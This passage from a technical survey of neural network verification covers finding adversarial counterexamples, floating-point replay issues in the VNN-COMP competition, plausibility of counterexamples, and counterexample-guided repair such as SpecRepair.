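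The unfinished cases limit what one can conclude, because Reluplex finished mainly where counterexamples were close, and the attack may have done better or worse elsewhere. For the ordinary network in the maximum norm, the attack's distances averaged 0.042 over the 38 finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the other 52 must have averaged about 0.078. Reluplex was especially slow with the L1 norm. It can express an absolute value only through a ReLU, as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, so measuring L1 distance adds 784 ReLUs to the network's 72.

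Tjeng and colleagues found the minimum distance to a counterexample for each of 100 digits on networks with two or three layers of 20 neurons, and every run finished. In the maximum norm, their solver was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, but they took Reluplex's times from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) instead of measuring them on their own machine. The best distance that incomplete verifiers could certify was less than half the true minimum. Tjeng and colleagues did not compare the minima with distances found by attacks.

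To evaluate attacks, Tjeng and colleagues instead fixed the permitted distance and counted the digits on which PGD missed a counterexample. On a network trained for a distance of 0.1, PGD found counterexamples for 4.11% of the test digits, and the exact solver found them for 4.38%. On a network trained for 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%. These figures include digits that the network misclassifies without any change. Excluding those, PGD missed 11% of the digits that had a counterexample at 0.1 and 43% at 0.4. Its misses were concentrated on digits whose nearest counterexample lay just inside the permitted distance. They observed that a developer could exploit this by training a network to have its counterexamples there, much as SoundnessBench later did.

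Both experiments used networks and solvers that are now outdated, but a much larger comparison followed. Marro and Lombardi used Tjeng and colleagues' program, MIPVerify, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three architectures of between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters in three ways. They ran six attacks plus random noise on every image and kept the closest counterexample. On average, its distance from the original image was 4.1% greater than the proved minimum on MNIST and 2.2% greater on CIFAR-10. The difference was less than one 8-bit brightness step for 80% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases.

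The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one hour on one core for each combination of image and network. A lighter set of attacks took eight hours on a desktop computer and came within 4.7% and 2.0% of the true minimum distance. The overestimate was so regular that a straight line predicted the true distance almost perfectly. Someone who needs only an estimate of the minimum, without a guarantee, therefore gains little from the exact solver on networks like these.

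Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases that the solver failed to settle, and the attacks may well do worse on those. The CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of images correctly, far below current standards. The results also don't show that attacks get closer to the minimum as n grows. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, which has four times as many inputs as MNIST, but the images and networks differ too.

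On larger networks, researchers usually know only a range for the distance to the nearest counterexample. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used PGD to find the upper end and linear programs to certify the lower end for ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified distance was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's. In the experiments above with known minima, attacks in the maximum norm were off by about 2% to 12% on average, while the best certified distances were less than half the true minimum. So most of the gap on the larger networks is probably due to certified distances that are too low.

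### Approximating the minimum

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has a counterexample within a given distance is NP-complete for all the norms used here. Approximating the minimum distance is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* studies programs that certify a distance within which no counterexample exists. It shows that for the L1 norm, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee that this distance is within a factor better than about ln N of the true minimum, where N is the number of neurons rather than inputs. ln N is 4.6 for 100 neurons and 9.2 for 10,000. The result describes how the factor must grow on the worst networks, so attacks and solvers may still do much better on trained ones.

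Searching for the largest violation instead does not avoid the difficulty, because finding the worst input in a box is also NP-hard, as *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows.

### From a point to a region

The easiest way to estimate how much of the permitted region is counterexamples is to sample points from it and record the share that are. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this share the adversarial density and looks for the largest distance within which it stays below one in 1,000. In the running example with two inputs and the reference at the centre, that distance is 0.419, slightly more than the minimum of 0.4. With four or more inputs, even the entire cube has a density below one in 1,000, so the method would find nothing to report at any distance.

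A counterexample can also give an exact description of the points around it. The inputs that leave every ReLU in the same on or off state form a polytope, a region with flat faces, on which the network is linear. The output condition is therefore a set of linear inequalities on the inputs in that region. In the running example, the neuron is on at (0.95, 0.9). Keeping it on requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, and breaking the specification requires x₁ + x₂ > 1.8. Together with the limits of 1 on each input, these inequalities describe the whole triangle, starting from a single point. For n inputs the description needs only n + 1 inequalities, although the set's volume shrinks to almost nothing as n grows.

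*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this step in a procedure called Mosaic. Its specifications come from the physics of moving vehicles and contain products and powers, which ordinary verifiers can't handle. Mosaic replaces these with linear approximations, uses a verifier to find a candidate counterexample, and widens the candidate to the polytope that contains it. The network is linear on that polytope, so a general solver can check the original specification there exactly, with at most one unknown per input. For one network, the approximation alone gave only spurious counterexamples, and the exact check ruled them out, proving that the network met its specification. In the worst case, the check takes doubly exponential time in the number of inputs, so it suits controllers with few inputs.

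They tested networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with 270 ReLUs each and three inputs that vary: relative height, the aircraft's own vertical speed and the time until a near-collision. Two of the eight networks were safe when the other aircraft flew level. For the other six, Mosaic listed every polytope that contains counterexamples:

| Previous advisory | Counterexample regions | Hours to the first | Hours to list all |
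|---|---|---|---|
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |

The first counterexample region was found sooner in networks that had more of them, much as sampling takes less time when counterexamples fill a larger share of the input space. The number of regions doesn't measure their volume, however, since a single polytope can be tiny or can cover most of the violating set.

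Ladner and colleagues note that NNV can also construct the complete violating set. It uses star sets, which describe points as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear inequalities on the weights. When a ReLU is on for some points in a set and off for others, the exact method splits the set in two. The same weights describe both the inputs and the outputs, so once NNV has found the outputs that break the specification, it can identify the inputs that produce them. *NNV* (2020) also describes a faster, approximate method, but its sets include outputs the network never produces, so it can't construct the exact violating set.

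Listing everything is out of reach for most image classifiers, and Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, settle for one large box that provably contains only counterexamples. Their method, PARADE, works as follows:

1. Run an attack many times and fit a box around the counterexamples it finds.
2. Ask a verifier for a linear bound that shows whether every point in the box is a counterexample. If so, stop.
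3. Otherwise, use the bound to cut the box back, keeping the sum of its side lengths as large as possible, and return to step 2.

In the running example, suppose the attack finds (0.95, 0.9), (0.9, 0.97) and (1, 0.88). The box around them runs from 0.9 to 1 in the first input and from 0.88 to 0.97 in the second. Its lowest corner, (0.9, 0.88), gives an output of 0.28, which the specification allows, so PARADE has to raise the lower limits by slightly more than 0.02 in total. It can do this by raising only one of them.

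A box can cover only a small part of this violating set when there are many inputs. The largest box inside the set has sides of 0.2/n, and it covers half of the triangle for n = 2 but only 0.04% of the set for n = 10. PARADE can therefore also produce regions with slanted faces, though this takes longer.

On five image classifiers, PARADE found a proved box with more than 1,000 images in 193 of 194 cases. A simpler method that shrinks all sides equally did so in 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, the median box contained 10⁵⁷³ images and took about two minutes to find. Much of that size comes from the number of inputs, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each value has 256 possible levels, the box allows an average of about 1.5 levels per value. The median box on one MNIST network contained 10⁴⁹⁴ images, an average of more than four levels for each of 784 pixels.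 It is therefore much wider, even though it contains fewer images.

Dimitrov and colleagues also tested 24 regions that an earlier method had checked only by sampling. Each region covered a range of rotations, scalings and shearings of a digit, and on average 95.5% of the sampled points were counterexamples. They then sampled a box in the corner of each region nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half of the points sampled in that corner were counterexamples, and in nine, none were. Checking a region only by sampling can therefore make its counterexamples seem closer to the original image than they are.

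## Whether a counterexample is real and plausible

A counterexample is real if the deployed network violates the specification at that input. The counterexamples closest to a reference input barely violate it, so a small arithmetic error can determine whether they are real. Even a real counterexample may be of little interest if no camera or sensor would ever produce it.

### When a solver's answer fails on replay

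Loose bounds cause the spurious counterexamples that branch and bound discards. A verifier that encodes the network exactly can also return a false counterexample, because its solver works with tolerances. The mixed-integer encoding described earlier gives each ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and one of its inequalities is

y ≤ z − l(1 − a),

where z is the value before the ReLU, y is the output and l is the lowest value that z can take. When a is 1, y can't exceed z. Suppose the solver accepts any a within 0.00001 of a whole number. In the running example l is −(n − 0.5), so at a = 0.99999 the output y may exceed z by (n − 0.5) × 0.00001. That is 0.000015 for two inputs but 0.3 for 30,000. An input whose true output is 0.05 could then appear to give almost 0.35 and break the limit of 0.3.

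Running the network once on the input reveals this error. Falsifiers find counterexamples by running the network, so it affects only verifiers that don't check their solver's answer.

Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that processed them after the search.

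### One network file, several outputs

Most machine-learning software stores numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits, and rounds after every operation. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the competition's format for network files, doesn't prescribe this order. As a result, the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

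More inputs can make the differences larger. In the running example with 32,768 inputs, all equal to 0.99999, the shortfalls add up to about 0.33, so the output should be about 0.17, which the specification allows. In single precision, a program that adds the inputs in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, gets 0.172, but one that adds the inputs one at a time gets 0.496, which violates the specification. Once the second program's running total passes 256, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.00003 or more apart, so adding 0.99999 has the same effect as adding 1. Few real neurons subtract such a large constant from such a large sum, so the differences are usually much smaller.

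Rounding can also produce violations that don't exist in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. In single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15, but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where single-precision numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up by enough to outweigh the rise in the numerator. The deployed program therefore breaks the rule, although a verifier that works with real numbers would prove that the rule always holds.

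One remedy is to verify the program that will actually run. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 C programs with known answers, from single functions to whole networks, and ran eight general software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

With a single input, you can test every value. Manino and colleagues did this for 58 expected properties of standard mathematical functions and found that 16 of them fail in floating point. Testing all of the about 4.3 billion 32-bit values takes 72 minutes at a million queries a second. With two inputs, testing every pair of values at that rate would take about 585,000 years.

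Manino and colleagues translated the networks of two competition benchmarks into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had reported. Most of the counterexamples also worked in C, where the networks violated 206 of the 208 specifications that verifiers had found violated. For the other two specifications, none of the 11 reported counterexamples worked. These networks have 3 to 14 inputs, so the test doesn't show how often counterexamples fail on networks with thousands of inputs.

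### How the competition decides

In 2021, tools in VNN-COMP didn't have to supply a counterexample when they reported a violation. If tools disagreed, the organisers could accept the majority answer or count an answer as wrong only when a single tool differed from all the others. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) acknowledges that the outlier may have been right under either rule. The choice of rule affected the ranking, and the organisers awarded two third places.

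A tool that reports a counterexample must now supply the input itself, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input in ONNX Runtime. Under the scoring described earlier, one invalid counterexample loses as many points as 15 correct answers gain.

In 2025 the competition's organisers noticed for the first time that a counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the results both with and without a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers in the regular track from 62 to 495, because it let through more counterexamples, and these contradicted 433 claims that a specification holds. SobolBox had made 382 of those claims, without proofs. Two came from PyRAT, whose developers designed it to stay sound under floating-point rounding. Either PyRAT made an error in those two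 cases, or the counterexamples exist only because of the tolerance.

A tolerance on the inputs is especially risky when there are many of them. The running example always satisfies the specification "output at most 0.5". If each input may exceed 1 by one millionth, the output can exceed 0.5 by n millionths, which is 0.000002 for two inputs and 0.03 for 30,000. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs and sorted counterexamples into three classes:

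- If the input meets its condition exactly and the replayed output breaks the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct. Any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If the input meets its condition exactly but the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but nobody who claimed a proof loses any.
- Any other counterexample is wrong.

Under the second rule, two opposite answers can both earn full points. If the limit in the running example is 0.50005, one tool can prove that the specification holds while another submits (1, 1) as a counterexample, where the output is 0.5, just 0.00005 short of a violation. Ladner and colleagues call the rules a compromise. They replay each counterexample on the processor of the machine type the team chose, so a very close case could still depend on the hardware.

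A tool can avoid these disputes by looking for counterexamples that violate the specification by a clear margin. If it searches for an output above 0.31 instead of 0.3, ordinary rounding differences won't matter. However, the counterexamples will be slightly farther from the reference input, and the tool will miss violations where the output never exceeds 0.31.

### Why most of a box is noise

A specification for images usually lets each pixel vary independently within its own range, so the permitted images form a box. Changes in lighting, focus or camera position mostly alter neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. One way to measure how rare such changes are in the box is to divide the image into pairs of neighbouring pixels and count a pair as matched if its two changes differ by at most a tenth of the permitted range. On average, 19% of the pairs match at a random point in the box. The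 table shows the fraction of the box in which at least half of the pairs match.

| Pixels | Share of the box |
|---|---|
| 100 | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 784 | less than 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 30,000 | less than 10⁻¹⁵⁸⁰ |

The width of the box affects what the images look like, but not these figures. In a narrow box, the original picture stays recognisable under faint noise, but when the box covers the full range of every pixel, as in the DroNet specification, almost every image is pure noise.

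Falsifiers and verifiers pick points systematically, but their methods don't favor plausible ones. PGD and linear bounds both tend to lead to corners of the box, where every pixel is at its lowest or highest allowed value.

In the 2025 competition's MetaRoom benchmark, for example, networks recognise indoor objects while a camera moves or turns slightly. A single number describes the movement, but the specification gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own range. The resulting box contains every image along the movement, but also a great many combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. A proof for the box therefore covers all the real movements, but a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never produce.

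This is less of a problem for networks with few inputs. The five inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, and most combinations of them describe an encounter that could happen.

### Searching a generative model

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called latent variables, into an example that resembles its training data. If an engineer connects its output to the input of a classifier, a tool can search over the latent variables, and every candidate is an image the model can produce. The cGAN benchmark in VNN-COMP works this way. Its generator turns five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle, into a camera image of the road ahead. The search covers five numbers instead of all the pixels, but it misses any real image that the generator can't produce.

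*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) also controls how typical the images are. It uses a flow, a generative network that can run backwards, so every image corresponds to exactly one latent point. This requires as many latent variables as pixels. The images of handwritten digits have 10 by 10 pixels, so the latent space has 100 dimensions, and searching it involves as many variables as searching the images directly.

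A typical layer of the flow leaves some values unchanged and adds a function of them to the others, for example

y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁).

Subtracting ReLU(y₁) from y₂ undoes the step. The layer shifts points without compressing or spreading them, so it preserves probability density. Other layers may rescale the space, but they change every density by the same factor. The most probable latent points therefore become the most probable images. Abu Zaid and colleagues choose a latent distribution whose density depends only on the L1 distance from zero and falls as that distance grows. The most typical 1% of images then come from the latent points within a certain L1 distance of zero. Linear inequalities can describe this region, so ordinary verifiers can use the condition.

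In the running example with two inputs, suppose each input is 0.5 + 0.05z, where the two latent variables z are drawn independently from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero. In 99% of samples, the latent variables' L1 distance from zero is at most 6.64, so the inputs add up to at most 1.33 and the output is 0. The specification therefore holds for the most typical 99% of inputs, although (1, 1) still violates it. Every counterexample has a latent L1 distance above 16, which occurs in fewer than two samples per million.

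Abu Zaid and colleagues tested a simple digit classifier against the rule that any image it labels as a 7 must get a confidence above a threshold, and repeated the test for 8. The solver returned noise when it could use any image, but returned images that look like a 7 and an 8 when it was limited to the most typical 1%. The researchers also searched for overconfident answers on the digits 0 and 9, with similar results. The evidence is a handful of pictures that they judged by eye. They also found that changing the confidence threshold could produce less typical images from the same set of allowed images.

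High density doesn't guarantee a typical image. With 100 Laplace variables, the densest region containing 1% of the probability extends to an L1 distance of about 78 from zero. It includes points where one variable is close to 78 and the others are zero, although a given variable has only about a 10⁻³⁴ chance of being that far from zero. A solver that tends to return extreme points could well return one of these.

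In the runtime experiments, Abu Zaid and colleagues timed proofs by two verifiers, Marabou and ERAN. For classifiers with 1 to 15 layers, both verifiers' runtimes grew linearly with depth, though Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN. The researchers then kept the smallest classifier and widened the searched region. Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds. Every classifier had 100 inputs, so the experiments don't show how runtime changes as inputs are added.

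When the region is restricted to the most typical 1% of digits, a counterexample is a convincing fault, but a proof leaves the other 99% uncovered. The proof also depends on how well the flow has learned what digits look like.

### Whether the new label is wrong

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues argued in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025) that existing work often overlooks whether its counterexamples are genuine. If a slightly altered 0 also looks like a 6, and the network calls it a 6, they consider the counterexample a false positive. To estimate how common this is, they used α,β-CROWN to find counterexamples for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then asked a group of other classifiers to label each altered image. They accepted a label if about 30% of the group chose it.

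The published counts add up to 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 for photographs (3.4%). Afzal and colleagues give rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, but these match only the first network and setting in each table. They also checked that part of the results by hand. They judged 79 of 695 counterexamples for digits to be false positives, which is 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. For photographs, they judged 35 of 615 to be false positives (5.7%).

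They then relaxed the specification to allow any label that the group considered acceptable for the original image. On the same digit network, the number of images with a counterexample fell from 695 to 682, out of 993. The group had disputed 48 of the original counterexamples, so most of those images had another counterexample nearby with a label that the group rejected. As Afzal and colleagues conclude, the standard specification is somewhat too strict, but relaxing it changed the verdict for only 13 images.

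Their test checks the label but not whether the image could occur. If faint noise makes the network read a clear 1 as a 3, the counterexample is genuine by their definition, even if no scanner would add that noise.

### Attacking rules about concepts

An ordinary attack on a traffic-sign classifier only has to stop the network from recognising a stop sign. To test one of the concept rules from *Attack logics, not outputs*, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", an engineer would keep the trained network fixed and attach a small linear detector for each concept to one of its hidden layers. A counterexample to this rule would have to turn off the stop-sign output and also keep the "red" and "octagonal" detectors on.

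Fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, turns this into a quantity that a gradient search can increase. One version multiplies the scores for "red", "octagonal" and "not a stop sign". If the detectors give 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, and the stop-sign score is 0.3, the violation score is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.50. If the attack also lowers the octagon score to 0.1, the violation score falls to 0.06. The search therefore favours images to which the network itself gives high scores for red and octagonal but a low score for stop sign.

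The rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" can fail on an image that the network labels correctly, which an ordinary attack would never report. But the detectors use the same altered pixels as the rest of the network, and noise can fool them too, so the counterexamples could look just as implausible as before.

The paper's argument for a smaller search space relies on a proof that the outputs breaking such a rule are a subset of those breaking the plain rule about stop signs. But uniform sampling needs more queries to find a violation when the violating set is smaller. The paper includes no experiments, so whether the method improves speed or plausibility is unknown.

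### Why an implausible input can still matter

An implausible counterexample still refutes the specification as written, because the specification covers every input that meets its condition. An engineer who considers the input irrelevant can narrow the condition to exclude it, as Abu Zaid and colleagues do, and then check the new specification.

Whether a counterexample is plausible also depends on where the input comes from. *Attack logics, not outputs* distinguishes digital attacks, which can change pixels arbitrarily, from physical ones, which can make only realistic changes. Someone who can edit the image file can submit a picture of noise as easily as a picture of a 7, while someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign has far fewer options. A proof restricted to typical images gives no protection against the first attacker, whose images can lie outside the region the proof covers.

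Neither side of this argument has shown whether falsifiers or verifiers return more plausible counterexamples. Abu Zaid and colleagues got either noise or digits from the same kind of solver, depending on the region it searched. A gradient falsifier could also search the region that gave digits, since gradients pass back through the flow as they do through any other network. Afzal and colleagues used only α,β-CROWN, which normally starts with a PGD attack, and they don't separate the counterexamples found by PGD from those found by branch and bound.

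## Using counterexamples to repair and explain networks

An engineer who accepts a counterexample as a genuine fault will want to change the network. Retraining on that one input is rarely enough, because the network may still break the specification nearby or somewhere else entirely. Counterexample-guided repair therefore works as a loop:

1. Search for inputs that break the specification.
2. Adjust the weights until the network meets the specification at every counterexample found so far, while keeping its accuracy as high as possible.
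3. Search again, and return to step 2 if another counterexample turns up.
4. When the search finds nothing more, run a complete verifier. If it returns a proof, stop. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 2.

A falsifier can do all the searching until step 4, but only a verifier can end the loop with a guarantee. In the running example with ten inputs, only one in 3.7 billion starting points leads PGD to a counterexample. A loop that used PGD alone would almost certainly stop in the first round and return the original network, which still outputs 0.5 at the all-ones corner.

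### Repairing the running example

In the running example with two inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − c), the repair may change only the constant c, which starts at 1.5. The output must stay at or below 0.3, and c should change as little as possible.

If the search returns the worst counterexample, (1, 1), the repair has to lower 2 − c to 0.3, so c rises to 1.7. No other input gives a higher output than (1, 1), so one round is enough. If the search returns (0.95, 0.9) instead, c only has to rise to 1.55. The output at (1, 1) is then 0.45, which is still above 0.3, so the loop needs at least one more round.

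The repair also changes outputs that already met the specification. With c = 1.7, the output at (0.95, 0.8) falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Subtracting a second neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.8), from the original network would cap the output at 0.3 without changing any permitted output, but it would change the architecture.

### SpecRepair

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, describe a tool that keeps the architecture and resumes training with an extra penalty. If hᵢ(θ) is the violation margin at the i-th counterexample when the network has weights θ, SpecRepair minimises

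loss(θ) + μ₁ · max(0, −h₁(θ)) + μ₂ · max(0, −h₂(θ)) + …

The first term is the original training loss, which preserves accuracy. Each penalty is zero once the network meets the specification at that counterexample. The tool adjusts the weights μ between rounds of training, since a weight that is too small can leave a counterexample unrepaired. Suppose the loss in the running example is (c − 1.5)² and the only counterexample is (1, 1). With μ = 0.2, training settles at c = 1.6, where (1, 1) still gives 0.4. With μ = 0.4 or more, it settles at exactly c = 1.7.

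SpecRepair finds counterexamples with a global optimiser, SpecAttack, which minimises the margin over the input region. It runs a verifier only after SpecAttack finds no counterexamples, and typically runs it once. If the original training data are missing, SpecRepair can sample inputs and use the original network's outputs as targets.

On ACAS Xu and two image benchmarks, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that SpecRepair produced safe networks more often than comparable methods, in less time and without harming accuracy. One alternative uses the verifier Marabou to compute new weights directly, which limits it to small networks. Another, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, guarantees the smallest possible change, but on networks the size of ACAS Xu it can handle only two-dimensional input regions.

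### Does the loop always end?

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat repair as a single optimisation problem: minimise a cost, such as the training loss, subject to the margin being at least zero at every input in the region. That is infinitely many constraints, one per input, and problems of this kind belong to a field called robust optimisation. The repair loop replaces the infinite list with a finite one that grows each round. If the loop ends, the result is optimal for the full problem too, because it minimises the cost under fewer constraints and happens to satisfy them all. (If training finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem.)

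For some simple models, they prove that the loop ends if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. When the margin is linear in the input, its lowest value over a box is at a corner. A box has finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one already on the list. The repaired network meets the specification at that corner, and no other input is worse, so the network meets the specification everywhere in the box. The same argument covers a single ReLU neuron, and therefore the running example.

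The number of rounds is finite but may be very large. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so the upper bound is 32 rounds for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image. The running example needs one round for any n only because the same corner is always the worst.

| Model | Input region | Counterexample used | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | bounded, with flat faces | worst | yes |
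| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | box | worst | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | worst | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | worst | not always |
| Even a linear model | bounded | any | not always |

The proof for unbounded regions uses a network with one adjustable weight θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. Setting θ to −1 works, but the repair minimizes the first output, which is 0 only when θ is 0 or more. At the starting value θ = 0, the input x = 5 gives a total of 0, and raising θ to 6 fixes that. Then x = 10 breaks the specification, θ goes to 11, and so on, further from the solution each time. Practical specifications have bounded regions, where the counterexamples can't grow without limit like this, and whether repair always terminates for them is an open question.

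The last row of the table matters when choosing a search method, because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues show that this can keep the loop going forever, even for a linear model with one input. The same can happen in the running example if the verifier returns inputs that add up to 1.85, then 1.875, then 1.8875, and keeps halving the remaining distance to 1.9. Each input is a real counterexample when the verifier returns it, but the constant c only approaches 1.6 and never reaches 1.7.

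A verifier is very unlikely to do this, and a small safety margin rules it out here. If each repair has to bring the output down to 0.2999 instead of 0.3, every round raises c by more than 0.0001, so the loop ends within 2,000 rounds. Their experiments used a margin of that size.

### Worst counterexamples against quick ones

Those experiments compared four sources of counterexamples. Two used only the verifier ERAN, which either ran until it had the worst counterexample or stopped at the first one. ERAN was complete here because it used exact solvers and input splitting, unlike the version that found no violations in the tests of Shriver and colleagues. The other two began with a falsifier, SpecAttack or BIM, and switched to the early-stopping verifier once the falsifier found nothing more. The BIM in these experiments starts from ten random points, so it is closer to PGD as described earlier.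 Every search returned a single counterexample, and all retraining used SpecRepair's penalty method.

The networks were small, and the specifications were as follows:

- For ACAS Xu, 34 networks had to satisfy φ₂.
- A digit classifier with 97% accuracy had to become robust at 25 training images at a time, for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.
- A network with 20 neurons that predicts whether two particles collide had to become robust around ten inputs at a time.
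- Networks that locate a number in a sorted database had to stay within one block of the right place.

The next table shows how many repairs succeeded. ACAS Xu and MNIST had a limit of three hours per repair, the others one hour.

| Networks | Inputs | Repairs attempted | Worst | First found | BIM, then verifier | SpecAttack, then verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 34 | 28 | 34 | – | 34 |
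| MNIST | 784 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Particle collisions | 6 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Database index | 1 | 50 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

When repair used the worst counterexample, all the failures on ACAS Xu and MNIST were timeouts. Elsewhere, some repairs failed because retraining couldn't remove the counterexamples. None of the failures took unusually many rounds, so the endless loop that the theory allows didn't occur in practice.

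Boetius and colleagues' slides for the paper give the share of repairs in which each verifier mode did better. Times that differ by 30 seconds or less count as equal.

| Networks | Less time: worst | Less time: first found | Fewer rounds: worst | Fewer rounds: first found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0% | 97% | 79% | 18% |
| MNIST | 6% | 86% | 56% | 20% |
| Particle collisions | 9% | 10% | 56% | 28% |
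| Database index | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So a more severe violation is usually more useful per round, but repair still takes longer overall. If using the worst counterexample halves the number of rounds, it saves time only when finding it takes less than the combined time of finding any counterexample twice and retraining once. On the two larger sets of networks, it evidently took longer than that.

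More severe counterexamples didn't make the repaired networks more accurate either. On each set of networks, the median accuracy after repair differed by at most about one percentage point between the four sources of counterexamples. The detailed results list one ACAS Xu network repaired with SpecAttack as agreeing with the original on only 14.5% of inputs, while the others agree on more than 96%. This may be a misprint, because the network's average error is no larger than when it was repaired with the verifier alone.

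A falsifier can sometimes find a severe violation quickly, which avoids the trade-off. On MNIST, BIM was about ten times as fast as the early-stopping verifier and could find deeper violations. It gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, while the verifier alone was fastest in 26% and SpecAttack in 2%. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples, while SpecAttack was about ten times as fast as the verifier. Boetius and colleagues say that SpecAttack's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it suits ACAS Xu, with five inputs, much better than MNIST, with 784. The two benchmarks also differ in the width of their input regions, which may have contributed to BIM's failure on ACAS Xu.

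Even there, SpecAttack's speed shortened the whole repair by less than one would expect. Using it sometimes led to extra rounds or left a network on which the final proof took longer. When a repair began with a falsifier, the verifier also often had to supply several more counterexamples before it could return a proof, although SpecRepair aims to call the verifier only once.

### When no search is needed

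For a linear model, the worst input is always at a corner, so one can solve the whole repair problem at once with one constraint per corner. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 linear models from the database index, each with one input and therefore two corners per property. The models had to predict a number's position to within 100 places, or within 150 in an easier version.

| Method | Within 100 | Within 150 |
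|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (adds counterexamples to the training data) | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| All corners at once | 72% | 97% |

The direct method finds a solution whenever one exists, so the other 28% of models can't meet the stricter specification with any weights. SpecRepair missed 14 of the 72 possible repairs, although it had only two rounds and Ouroboros had five. With n inputs, the direct method would need 2ⁿ constraints per property, so a loop that adds corners only as they come up becomes more attractive as n grows.

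### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also alternates between finding violations and changing the weights, but it doesn't require a proof. It attacks each batch of training examples anew, so a ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to each training step and makes training take roughly 11 times as long, regardless of the number of inputs. One pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images produces up to 60,000 altered images, most of which are probably mild violations or not violations at all.

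Adversarial training improves networks. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the nearest counterexamples were several times as far away after adversarial training, though the distances before and after came from different sets of finished cases. But adversarial training can't rule out violations that its attack misses, such as those planted in SoundnessBench, and training against new attacks can undo resistance to old ones. The repair loop avoids this loss by keeping every earlier counterexample as a constraint.

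The guarantee from repair is much narrower, however. Each repaired digit classifier had a proof for 25 training images, and Boetius and colleagues concede that specifications this small have no practical relevance. Adversarial training seems a better use of the same computing time if the goal is a classifier that resists attacks on images it hasn't seen. Repair makes more sense for a rule like φ₂, which covers a whole region of flight conditions and is either met or not.

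A third method, provably robust training, uses a verifier's bounds instead of counterexamples. It trains the network to improve those bounds, which makes later proofs easier. The method applies only to robustness specifications.

### Counterexamples as explanations

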